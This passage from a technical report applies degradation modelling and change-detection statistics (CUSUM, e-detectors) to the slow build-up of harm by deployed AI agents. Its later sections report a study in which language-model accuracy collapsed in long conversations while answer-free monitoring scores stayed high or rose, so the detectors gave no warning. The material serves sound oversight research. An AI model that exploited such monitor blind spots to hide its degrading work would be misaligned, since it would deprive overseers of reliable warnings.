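| Deployment | Slope per week | Level in week 8 | Reaches 20 in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 18 | 9 |

No deployment has reached the limit by week 8, so a Kaplan–Meier curve would still be at 1. If the slopes stay the same, one deployment will cross the limit in week 9, another in week 12, and the median crossing time will be 18 weeks. The slow deployments raise the average crossing time to 19.8 weeks, whereas dividing the distance of 18 by the average slope of 1.15 gives only 15.7 weeks. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the slopes vary as well as their average.

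With more data, a computer can draw thousands of sets of coefficients from the estimated distribution, trace the path each set produces and record when it crosses the limit. Sometimes a formula is enough. Meeker and colleagues show that if all units start at the same level and the logarithm of the slope is normally distributed, the logarithm of the crossing time is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. If the median slope is 1 per week and that standard deviation is 0.5, the median time to rise by 18 is 18 weeks. A tenth of deployments cross before week 9.5 and another tenth after week 34.

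The same fit gives crossing times for every limit, so it can show whether a different limit would reverse a comparison between two safeguards. But forecasts for slow deployments extend far beyond the data. If the slowest deployment's true slope is between 0.4 and 0.6, it will cross the limit between week 30 and week 45.

Meeker and colleagues give an example of how uncertain a long forecast can be. Engineers wanted to know what share of a type of amplifier chip would lose more than 0.5 decibels of power within 15 years at 80 °C, and they had about six months for testing. They ran 34 chips at 150, 195 or 237 °C to speed up the chemical reaction behind the power loss. (The published measurements are simulated, because the real ones were proprietary.)

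None of the seven chips tested at 150 °C failed in 4,000 hours, so failure times gave little information about them, but the path model could still use how much power they had lost. Using a standard equation for the effect of heat on chemical reactions, the model estimated that 14 percent of chips would fail within 15 years. The 90 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.5 to 64 percent, because few chips had been tested at 150 °C and the forecast extended far beyond the test conditions, and it still doesn't account for possible error in the equation.

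### Levels that move at random

In the general path model, each path is smooth and the scatter around it is measurement error, so a reading that is too high one week has no effect on the next. But if an agent actually leaves 30 extra duplicates one week, they are still there the week after. Random-process models therefore include this variation in the level itself.

The most common choice is a *Wiener process with drift*. Over *t* weeks, the level changes by a normally distributed amount with mean *mt* and variance *s*²*t*, regardless of what happened earlier. The drift *m* is the average slope, and the volatility *s* describes how much the level fluctuates. The time it takes to climb a distance *a* has

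mean *a*/*m* and variance *as*²/*m*³.

This follows from the distribution of crossing times that Yu, Karvonen-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) give in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression*. A rough argument gives the same variance. The climb takes *a*/*m* weeks on average, and by then the sum of the random changes has a standard deviation of *s*√(*a*/*m*). Each point the level is behind adds 1/*m* weeks, so the standard deviation of the crossing time is *s*√(*a*/*m*)/*m*. Squaring this gives the variance, *as*²/*m*³.

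For safeguards A and B from the earlier examples, with a limit of 20 and a volatility of 1, the results are as follows.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2 | 8 |
| Distance to the limit | 18 | 12 |
| Drift per week | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean crossing time | 18 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Standard deviation | √18 = 4.2 weeks | √96 = 9.8 weeks |
| Share that has crossed by week 18 | 55% | 30% |

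B takes six weeks longer than A to reach the limit on average, but its crossing times vary more than twice as much, even though the volatility is the same. With B's drift of 0.5, the level takes two weeks to make up a shortfall of one point, while under A it takes one. A manager who planned a cleanup of B's deployments for week 24 would be too late for many of them.

A Wiener process can fall as well as rise, so it suits the number of duplicates in a large program where agents add many and engineers remove many, or the net discrepancy in an account, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Yu and colleagues used it to model health because patients can improve.

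A *gamma process* can only rise. It suits the total harm an agent has added, before subtracting repairs, or the number of wrong records in a database that nobody corrects. Its crossing times are simple to calculate because a level that crosses the limit stays above it, so the chance of having crossed by week 18 equals the chance of being above the limit in week 18. With a Wiener process, a level can cross the limit and then drop back. Under A, half of the levels are above 20 in week 18, but 55 percent have been above 20 at some point by then.

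In a *compound Poisson process*, the level of harm stays the same between jumps, which occur at random times and vary in size. This model suits an agent that occasionally ruins a whole batch of records or sends a large payment to the wrong account. Suppose the jumps are always 20 points and come once every 20 weeks on average. The level then rises by an average of one point a week, as under A, but the first jump takes it past a limit 18 points away. The chance that this jump has happened is 5 percent by the end of the first week and 59 percent by week 18.

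Measuring the level would give no warning of that first jump, because the level stays flat until it happens. Survival methods work well here because each jump has a date. Many kinds of harm probably need a model with both jumps and a slow drift. In DELEGATE-52, for example, large drops accounted for most of the content that documents lost, and small drops for a little.

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) recommends the general path model over random processes for most purposes. The path model can more easily include conditions that change over time and knowledge of what causes the wear, but its confidence intervals may be too narrow when the scatter is large. Random-process models capture this uncertainty better, but give biased results if the analyst chooses the wrong trend.

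### How much more paths reveal than failure times

Suppose a company follows 20 deployments under safeguard A for ten weeks. Each has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 20 in that time, and there is an 86 percent chance that none will, which would leave the company with no crossing times. But it can still estimate the drift by dividing the total rise by the 200 deployment-weeks, with a standard error of 1/√200, or 0.07. If the estimate were 1, the 95 percent interval would be 0.86 to 1.14, which puts the mean crossing time between 16 and 21 weeks. This assumes that the readings are accurate and that the drift is the same for all the deployments and will not change.

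Lu, Meeker and Escobar (1996), in *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods*, compared the precision of path analysis and failure-time analysis for a simple path model. They varied the number of inspections, the size of the measurement error, and the part of the lifetime distribution to be estimated. Measurement error made path analysis less precise, but it was still more precise than failure-time analysis in all but extreme cases.

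Ma and Jin (2019) compared measuring units repeatedly with recording their failures, as ways to estimate the time by which 90 percent of units fail. For one Wiener process, in a test as long as the average lifetime, measuring 42 units three times each was as precise as recording the failures among 92 units. About two thirds of units would fail during such a test, so paths can be more informative than failure records even when failures are common.

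Their formulas also help in planning audits. If readings are exact, taking more of them over the same period improves the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of drift, which depends only on the total rise and total time. If readings contain errors and auditors measure each deployment only once, all at the same age, they cannot tell measurement error from volatility.

Analysts can also combine paths with failure times. In *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006) simulated 80 items that were 20 years old, four of which had failed, all in the last two years. The researchers added 20 measurements of condition, one for each year of age. The typical simulated item would fail at 28 years, and their estimates imply about 30. The forecasts were quite uncertain only a few years ahead. The researchers considered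 them much better than failure times alone would have allowed, but did not quantify the improvement.

They also estimated the condition at which items fail instead of assuming it. New items scored 100 and the true failure point was 20. The estimate was 17.6, but its 90 percent interval was wide, from 2.3 to 34.6. A company estimating how much duplication makes a program unworkable would have the same problem if only a few of its programs had become unworkable.

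### Threshold regression

Often an analyst knows when events happened but cannot observe the level that led to them. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which an event occurs when a hidden process, such as a patient's declining health, first reaches a threshold. *Threshold regression* estimates how other factors affect this process. For a Wiener process with a volatility of 1, one version is

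log *a* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*z* and *m* = *d*₀ + *d*₁*z*,

where *a* is the starting distance from the threshold, *m* is the drift towards it, and *z* is 1 for deployments with a new safeguard and 0 for the others. The coefficient *c*₁ shows whether the safeguard changes the starting distance, and *d*₁ whether it changes the drift. A single hazard ratio would combine the two effects.

Event times alone may not be enough to separate distance from drift, because the mean crossing time depends only on their ratio. A distance of 18 with a drift of 1 has the same mean, 18 weeks, as a distance of 9 with a drift of 0.5. The standard deviations differ (4.2 and 8.5 weeks), but censoring can hide the late crossings that would reveal the difference. Lee and Whitmore warn that censoring and small samples make it hard to tell whether a factor affects distance or drift. Measuring each deployment's level once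 at the start would solve much of the problem, if that is possible.

Some deployments may never reach the limit. If engineers repair harm faster than agents add it, the drift is away from the limit, and the probability of ever reaching it is exp(−2*a*|*m*|/*s*²). For a distance *a* of 10, a drift *m* of −0.1 a week and a volatility *s* of 1, this is exp(−2), or 14 percent. An average crossing time would be meaningless here, but safeguards can still be compared by the probability of ever reaching the limit.

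Lee and Whitmore also discuss *running time*, which measures how much wear a unit has been exposed to instead of how many days have passed. In a study of lung cancer in railway workers, time on the job counted at different rates depending on the job's exposure to diesel exhaust. Measured in an ideal running time, the level would change steadily, with almost no random variation. The Vancouver index came close to this when time was measured by the number of recalculations instead of by the calendar. For agents, running time could be a count of actions that gives large edits more weight than small ones.

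### Kidney function as a precedent

Kidney researchers have tested whether clinical trials can use the slope of patients' kidney function, meaning how fast it changes over time, in place of an event such as kidney failure. They measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood. Trials traditionally waited until patients' kidneys failed or the level of creatinine, a waste product, doubled in their blood. In *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*, Odler and Fu (2024) point out that this takes many patients and long follow-up, and that the result depends on the few patients who decline fastest. By contrast, the slope of GFR can be measured in every patient.

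Inker and colleagues checked whether treatments that improve the slope also prevent kidney failure. Their earlier meta-analysis covered 47 trials with 60,620 patients, according to *Guidelines for clinical evaluation of chronic kidney disease in early stages*. A later one covered the 66 trials mentioned earlier, with 186,312 patients and 17 treatments. For each trial, they compared the treatment's effect on the slope over three years with its effect on the clinical outcome, usually defined as dialysis or a transplant, a doubling of creatinine, or a GFR below 15.

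*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* gives an *R*² of 0.97 (95 percent interval 0.82 to 1.00) for the relationship between a treatment's effect on the slope and its effect on the clinical outcome, where 1 would mean that the first predicts the second perfectly. If a treatment slowed the decline by an additional 0.75 ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface a year, the hazard of the clinical outcome was 23 percent lower on average (interval 20 to 27). A treatment with no effect on the slope probably had little effect on the outcome either.

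The slope is less reliable when a treatment changes kidney function immediately. A 2018 workshop held by the US National Kidney Foundation with US and European drug regulators accepted the slope as an endpoint for early disease, provided the treatment had no such effect, according to *Surrogate endpoints in diabetic kidney disease*. A new safeguard for agents could have the same problem. Suppose introducing it includes a cleanup that removes 6 points of harm, after which the level rises by 1 point a week as before. Measured from just before the cleanup, the average slope is 0.5 points a week over 12 weeks and 0.88 over a year. A 12-week trial would make the safeguard appear to halve the growth of harm, although it doesn't slow that growth.

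The same improvement in slope can also matter more for some patients than for others. *Clinically meaningful eGFR slope as a surrogate endpoint differs across CKD stages*, a study of 2,713 Japanese patients, estimated how much slower the decline over a year had to be to go with a 20 percent lower risk of later needing dialysis or a transplant. It had to be slower by 1.91 units a year in stage 3 of the disease, but only by 1.12 in stage 4 and 1.06 in stage 5. The relationship was weaker when the researchers measured the slope over a shorter period. Similarly, a given slope of harm in code could matter more in a program that is already hard to change.

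Events are still useful endpoints when decline is fast. A 2017 conference of KDIGO, an organisation that publishes kidney-care guidelines, favoured the slope for slow decline. *Allograft Function as Endpoint for Clinical Trials in Kidney Transplantation* reports that, for patients with a GFR below 45 or a loss of more than 5 units a year, the conference considered a 30 to 40 percent decline or kidney failure a practical endpoint. Similarly, if an agent's errors reach a lender's limit within weeks, a company can count how many deployments reach it.

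The kidney slope became credible because dozens of trials measured both the slope and the outcome. Code would need similar evidence, because the link between complexity scores and later trouble is still weak. A path model could estimate the slope of a complexity score very precisely and still be of little use for predicting future costs. Accounts don't need such evidence, because a discrepancy in a ledger is itself the harm.

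### Whether an agent's path will continue

The amplifier chips degraded through one chemical reaction, at a constant temperature, and nobody repaired them during the test. An agent's working conditions are much less stable. Suppose the level starts at 2 and rises by 1 a week, so a forecast made in week 10 has it reaching 20 in week 18. If the company then switches to a model that adds only 0.4 a week, the level will reach 20 in week 30. A busier workload could make it reach 20 sooner.

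Slopes can also change while the model stays the same. GPT 5.4's losses in DELEGATE-52 slowed sharply after the first 20 interactions. A straight line through those interactions would have predicted a further loss of 108 points over the next 80 interactions, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

Repairs can cause a similar error. In the earlier example where agents add 40 duplicates a week and engineers remove 4 percent of those present, the program has about 335 duplicates after ten weeks. A straight line through that point reaches 1,200 in week 36, but the actual number levels off at 1,000. A Wiener process with constant drift would be wrong for the same reason. Lee and Whitmore describe an alternative, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which tends to return to a fixed level.

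Large cleanups are harder to model because they come in bursts. If engineers remove a third of all duplicates in one week, the level drops suddenly, and the slope afterwards may differ because the agent has fewer bad examples to copy. Lee and Whitmore doubt that a repaired system continues on the same path. Recording each large repair separately and estimating the slope again afterwards is safer than fitting one line through the whole period.

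Path models can include conditions that change over time. Clark and colleagues describe a study of 36 coated specimens left outdoors in Maryland, in which sensors recorded ultraviolet light, temperature and humidity while the coating degraded. A company could similarly record the model version, the number of tasks and the hours spent on repairs. These records would help explain past changes in slope, but a forecast would also require predicting which model the company will use and how much repair it will do. If the company will use a model that has not been released yet, the forecast has no slope to use for it.

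A company can check its model of the path by fitting it to the first part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. If a model fitted to January through June gives a 90 percent range for each deployment's level in September, about nine in ten actual levels should fall within their ranges. If only half do, the company should not use the model to predict the following year. Comparing two safeguards over the same months doesn't require as accurate a model, because a new AI model or a change in workload affects both, though perhaps not equally.

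It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a full degradation model to data from AI agents. In 2021, Hong and colleagues found little analysis of AI reliability data, but their survey predates today's agents. SlopCodeBench now provides some of the repeated measurements that a path model needs, because it scored each program after each of three to eight checkpoints. An analyst could use these scores to estimate how much the rate of degradation varies between programs, and to test whether early scores predict later ones. The results would apply only to programs that no person repairs, so forecasts for real projects would also need data on maintenance.

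## Detecting slow drift while it is happening

A forecast of when harm will reach a limit becomes wrong if the rate at which harm accumulates changes, so a company also needs to notice such a change soon after it starts. Most of the methods in this section come from factories, which have long had the same problem with machines that slip out of adjustment. The worked examples use invented numbers.

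### Adding up small excesses

Walter Shewhart's control charts, the earliest of these methods, raise an alarm when a single reading falls outside set limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that such a chart ignores all earlier readings, so it can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the readings up instead, a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

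Suppose an agent normally adds 40 duplicate functions a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company wants to know if the average rises to 50. Every week, CUSUM subtracts 45 from the count and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum is negative, it goes back to zero. If it exceeds a limit, here 50, the company gets an alarm. In symbols, for a count of *x*ₙ in week *n*,

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − 45).

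The 45 is halfway between the normal average and the average the company wants to detect. According to Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this midpoint is the best choice for a shift of that size. In this run, the agent's average rises to 50 at the start of week 5.

| Week | Duplicates added | Count minus 45 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 6 | 6 |
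| 3 | 43 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 35 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 47 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 61 | 16 | 25 |
| 8 | 44 | −1 | 24 |
| 9 | 55 | 10 | 34 |
| 10 | 53 | 8 | 42 |
| 11 | 58 | 13 | 55 (alarm) |

No weekly count reaches the usual limit on a Shewhart chart, which is three standard deviations above the mean. Here that limit is 70, and the highest count is 61. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, a Shewhart chart with that limit takes 44 weeks on average to detect the rise, while CUSUM takes about 10. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, one every 940 weeks on average instead of one every 740.

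The reset to zero matters because the sum tends to fall while nothing is wrong. Without the reset, a normal year would leave the sum at about −260. After the rise, the sum would gain only 5 a week, so it would need another year to get back to zero.

CUSUM can only detect a departure from the baseline. In this example, duplication rises by 40 a week even when the agent is behaving normally, and the sum stays near zero. The Vancouver index probably lost about the same amount per recalculation from its first day, so a detector with a baseline set from the first months would have missed the loss. The company should therefore set the baseline at a rate it has decided it can accept, which for an arithmetic error in an index is zero.

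### The price of detecting faint changes

A higher limit makes false alarms less frequent but also delays detection, so anyone setting the limit has to consider both. For CUSUM, statisticians usually quote the average delay for a change that begins when the sum is at zero, which is the worst case because the sum can't be any lower.

The general version of CUSUM works for any two known distributions. For each observation *x*, it adds log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), where *f*₀ is the probability density before the change and *f*₁ is the density after it. This score is positive when the observation is more likely under *f*₁. For normal data and a shift of *d* standard deviations, with *x* measured in standard deviations from the old average, the score is *d* × (*x* − *d*/2), which is why the simple version subtracts half the shift.

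After the change, the score averages

*D* = *d*²/2.

This is the information that each observation carries about the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A limit of log *γ* is enough to guarantee a false-alarm interval of at least *γ*, and the sum climbs towards it by *D* per observation. The classical result follows:

detection delay ≈ log(*γ*)/*D*.

Veeravalli and Banerjee also report that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm interval if the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are both known.

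With a false-alarm interval of 1,000, log *γ* is 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation carries 0.5 units of information per observation, so the formula gives a delay of about 14 observations. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation carries a hundredth as much information, so the formula gives about 1,400.

The second figure can't be right, because a detector that gives a false alarm every 1,000 observations will not take longer than that to go off once the readings have risen. The formula is accurate only if the false-alarm interval is much longer than the delay. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives more exact formulas, which put the delays at about 10 and 220 observations. The fainter shift takes around 20 times as long to detect, and the ratio approaches 100 only for very long false-alarm intervals.

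Veeravalli and Banerjee plot one simulated example of a shift this faint. They use a different detector, Shiryaev's, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened. The shift cannot be seen by eye, and the detector raises an alarm about 500 observations after it occurs.

If the company takes one reading a week, it needs more than four years to collect 220 observations. Measuring more often speeds up detection if the extra readings are independent, and so does combining deployments. If ten deployments shift by the same amount and vary independently, the average of their counts carries ten times as much information about the shift as one count.

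### Changes that keep growing

These results assume that the average jumps to a new value and stays there. Drift may instead start too small to notice and keep growing. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to such cases. It replaces the constant *D* with *g*(*n*), the total information in the first *n* observations after the change. When the false-alarm interval is long, the shortest possible delay is approximately the *n* at which *g*(*n*) reaches log *γ*.

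Suppose the average rises by *s* standard deviations per step while the baseline stays fixed. After *i* steps the shift is *si*, and that observation carries (*si*)²/2 units of information. Adding these up over *n* steps gives approximately

*g*(*n*) ≈ *s*²*n*³/6.

For *s* = 0.01 and a false-alarm interval of 1,000, setting this equal to 6.9 gives *n*³ = 414,000 and a delay of about 75 steps. By then the average has risen by three quarters of a standard deviation. This approximation has the same weakness as the formula for sudden shifts.

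More exact calculations give shorter delays than the approximation. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl*, a help page for software that calculates detection delays under drift, reproduces figures that Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of half a standard deviation, with roughly 740 steps between false alarms. On average, this detector took 52 steps to detect a trend of 0.01 and 187 steps to detect a trend of 0.001. The approximation gives 73 and 341 steps. It is a reasonable guide for the faster trend, but for the slower one it gives nearly twice the calculated delay.

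The slower trend may do more harm before anyone notices it. If the standard deviation is 10 duplicates a week, a trend of 0.01 standard deviations a week raises the agent's weekly output by 0.1 every week. After 52 weeks the agent is adding about 45 duplicates a week, and the program contains about 135 more than it would have at the old rate. With the slower trend, the agent is adding only 42 a week by week 187, but the program contains about 175 more than it would have at the old rate.

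Statisticians have studied several detectors for steady drift, including CUSUM. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compares CUSUM with Shewhart charts (with and without extra rules for runs of readings) and with charts that give recent readings more weight.

Liang and colleagues also consider changes that fade. For example, an update might make an agent careless, and engineers might then improve its instructions until its error rate is almost back to normal. If the information per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the total information grows so slowly that detectors perform very badly. The errors remain in the records, so reconciliation could still find them after the problem is no longer visible in the error rate.

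### Moving baselines

Many monitoring systems compare the latest reading with a recent one, such as last month's. This avoids choosing a fixed baseline and prevents repeated alarms about a known change, but it can miss a steady drift indefinitely.

If the level at time *t* is *a* + *bt*, where *b* is the slope, the difference from the level *L* steps earlier is

(*a* + *bt*) − (*a* + *b*(*t* − *L*)) = *bL*.

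An alarm that compares the current level with a recent one can miss a steady rise indefinitely, because the difference stays the same however long the rise continues. Suppose the level rises by 1 a week and the system raises an alarm if it is more than 10 above its value four weeks earlier. The difference is still 4 in the tenth year, when the level has passed 500. With a fixed baseline, the same limit would produce an alarm in week 11. Using the average of the previous *w* readings doesn't solve the problem, because if the level rises by *b* per reading, the latest reading is always *b*(*w* + 1)/2 above that average. Random variation may set off an alarm by chance, but this is no more likely in the tenth year than in the first. The rollover method in accounting has the same weakness, because it counts only the error added during the year.

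A fixed baseline can raise false alarms when an agent's work changes for good reasons. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of groups of agents in which fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while moving baselines shifted along with gradual change. One way to handle this is to keep the baseline fixed until a person has looked into a change and accepted it. If the agent starts adding more duplicates because it has twice as much work, the company can raise the baseline and record by how much and why. The company can later add up these entries to see how far the accepted rate has moved since the start, so that small, reasonable adjustments don't add up to a large change unnoticed.

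A moving baseline is still useful for detecting sudden damage, such as an agent ruining a batch of records overnight. The company can use both a moving and a fixed baseline, much as the SEC staff want companies to measure errors in two ways.

### E-detectors

The classical formulas require the exact distributions before and after the change. Nobody is likely to know these for an agent's errors, which may come in clusters and depend on the week's work. *E-detectors* avoid this requirement. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, define one as a running total *M* that is never negative and satisfies

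average of *M* at the time of stopping ≤ average time of stopping,

for every rule for when to stop and every distribution that counts as normal. If the rule is to raise an alarm when *M* reaches 1,000, the left side is at least 1,000. The right side is the false-alarm interval, so it must be at least 1,000 as well.

Such a total can be built from bets like those in the audit method of Shekhar and colleagues. Suppose auditors check a random batch of ledger entries every day and the company accepts an average of up to 10 percent wrong. Each day it adds an imaginary dollar to its stake and bets everything that the share is higher. If a share *x* of the day's batch is wrong, the new total is

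*M*ₙ = (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1) × (0.8 + 2*x*).

If exactly 10 percent are wrong, the second factor is 1, so the total grows only by the dollar added each day and reaches 1,000 on day 1,000. If the share varies but its expected value never exceeds 10 percent, whatever happened on earlier days, the bets do not make money on average and the false-alarm interval is still at least 1,000 days. The errors don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution.

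If the share rises to 30 percent, the factor becomes 1.4. Starting from zero, the total is 1.4 after one day, 3.4 after two and 6.1 after three, and it passes 1,000 on day 17. If the share rises only to 12 percent, the total takes 94 days to pass 1,000. Day-to-day variation would usually make both delays longer. A bolder bet would detect the large rise sooner but could be worse at detecting the small one, so Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors with different bets. The average is also an e-detector and keeps the same guarantee.

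They tried the method on game results from 2010 to 2018 for the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They treated an average margin of −1 point or lower per game as normal and looked for a rise above 1. Margins vary from season to season and are hard to model, but the method needed only a bound on their size, which they set at 80 points. They set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

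The false-alarm guarantee holds whether a change is sudden or gradual, since it concerns only the time before the change. How quickly an e-detector responds is a separate matter. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved a lower limit on the delay when many distributions count as normal. For long false-alarm intervals, no detector can do better than approximately

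log(*γ*)/*D*\*,

where *D*\* is the information that separates the new distribution from the normal one most similar to it. For measurements that stay within fixed bounds, they also constructed a detector that reaches this limit as the false-alarm interval grows.

As an example, suppose auditors check entries one at a time, up to 10 percent wrong is acceptable, and the rate jumps to 30 percent. The closest acceptable rate is 10 percent, so

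*D*\* = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) = 0.154.

With a false-alarm interval of 1,000 entries, the formula gives a delay of about 45 entries. Detection need not be much slower than this when the exact distribution is unknown, at least when false alarms are very rare. But the result assumes independent observations and a single jump, so it doesn't establish the best possible delay for slow drift.

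### Applying detectors to language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes how these methods could monitor a language model in use. The operator scores each interaction, which includes the prompt, the response and any feedback, and applies a detector to the series of scores. A score might record whether a person had to correct the answer. An alarm could lead to human review, a switch to a fallback system or suspending a feature. Xie stresses that interactions depend on one another, because users react to earlier answers and the model may see its own previous output. Guarantees that assume independent observations therefore may not hold.

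Xie's June 2026 paper is a discussion without experiments, and it leaves the choice of score to the operator. A November 2026 study tested several scores that an operator could calculate without knowing the right answers, and found that they did not reliably warn of a severe decline.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models in 100-turn conversations where they had to keep track of a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. One turn might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now held. A separate program calculated the correct answer at every turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 conversations, with the difficulty of the questions adjusted to each model.

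The models did this under two conditions. In one, they saw the whole conversation, including their own earlier answers. In the other, they saw only the current turn and a correct summary of the situation so far.

| | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 8% | 71% |

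The table gives the share of correct answers. The collapse also occurred in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions do not explain it. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10 to 14 percent with the full history and 82 to 86 percent with the summary.

### Scores that stay high while accuracy falls

Şenol calculated three scores that don't require knowing the right answer. *Consistency* measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked several times. *Coherence* is high when consecutive steps in its reasoning don't contradict each other, and *stability* is high when repeated responses have similar wording. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the full history fell from 61 to 8 percent. Its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, its coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47, and its consistency fell from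 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had dropped.

In Şenol's other experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B attempted 48 mathematics problems that arrived in four to nine pieces, with or without their own earlier replies in view. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90 to 69 percent and Mistral-7B's from 35 to 6 percent. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96 to 85 percent, which was not statistically significant. Şenol then arranged the finished sessions in a series, placing those that hid the earlier replies before those that showed them. After the switch, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell while its coherence and stability rose.

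A likely reason is that a model can reason correctly from a wrong stock figure. If its figure is 60 crates when the warehouse holds 40, it will subtract the next delivery correctly, give the same wrong answer every time and never contradict itself. These scores measure how consistent a model's answers are, so an operator watching for a fall in stability would have received no warning, and one watching for any change might have taken the rise for an improvement.

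### Why the detectors failed

Şenol tested five detectors, including CUSUM, on these scores and on accuracy itself. To count as an early warning, a score had to set off an alarm before accuracy did, keep false alarms to the intended rate, and do both across models. No score met this standard.

Besides the choice of scores, there was no healthy period to use as a baseline, because accuracy with the full history began to fall at the first turn. It collapsed even in the conversations meant to represent normal conditions.

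To get around this, Şenol also ran the detectors on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy changed mainly because the questions became harder or easier at set turns. CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 such changes for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3. A rule based on coherence reacted in 11 of the 18 conversations for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma 3, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed. A design fault also kept the monitor from raising an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version fixed this and caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model using accuracy, and 5 to 8 using coherence. Its alarm limits were set on GPT-4o-mini and did not transfer well. For Llama-3, the accuracy detector gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed.

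A single conversation also contains too little data. Suppose a detector averages right and wrong answers over the last *W* turns in *m* conversations. To detect a fall in accuracy from *p*₀ to *p*₁ with 80 percent probability, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a single check, the fall must be at least

(1.64 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/√(*mW*).

Starting from 80 percent accuracy and averaging over 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with 18. A real detector that checks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs larger falls. In Şenol's simulations, the falls needed were about 50, 20 and 10 points, respectively. The changes in difficulty had lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so even a detector with access to every right answer would have missed many of them in a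 single conversation.

The false-alarm rate is just as hard to establish from so few conversations. If a detector raises no alarm in any of the 12 unchanged conversations, the 95 percent upper bound on its false-alarm rate per conversation is still 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent.

None of the models is current, and stronger ones may not collapse in the same way. Şenol excluded Gemma 4 31B because it did too well on even the hardest questions, so testing the best models would require harder questions. The correct summary shortened the text, removed the model's earlier errors and supplied the right totals, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. A summary that the model wrote itself would probably help less. Şenol did not test some other possible warning signs, such as a difference between a model's answers with and without the conversation history.

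When an agent keeps stock records or accounts, the company can often monitor the accuracy of the entries, which is better than monitoring the quality of the agent's reasoning. It can reconcile a random sample of entries every day and apply CUSUM or an e-detector to the share that is wrong. Pooling the samples from many deployments makes it easier to detect a fall in accuracy that affects all of them, such as one caused by a new model version. Each deployment still needs its own, slower detector, because a problem in only one could disappear in the pooled average.

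Şenol recommends first showing that a detector can raise an alarm on data of the intended length, starting from a baseline free of the problem. A company could do this by copying its logs from a fully audited period, adding wrong entries at a slowly rising rate, and recording how many the copy contains when the detector raises an alarm.

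## Testing whether a safeguard slows the accumulation

Audits and detectors can show how much harm there is and whether it is growing faster. To credit a safeguard with an improvement, a company also needs to know how much harm there would have been without the safeguard. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Harm per week and harm per change

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a week, which together add 5 units of harm. After the company introduces an approval step, the agent makes 40 changes a week, which together add 3 units.

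| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100 | 40 |
| Harm added per week | 5 | 3 |
| Harm added per change | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Time to make 1,000 changes | 10 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Harm added by 1,000 changes | 50 | 75 |

Harm per week has fallen by 40 percent, but only because the agent makes fewer changes. Each change now adds 50 percent more harm than before. If the company had limited the agent to 40 changes a week without the approval step, those changes would have added 2 units of harm instead of 3.

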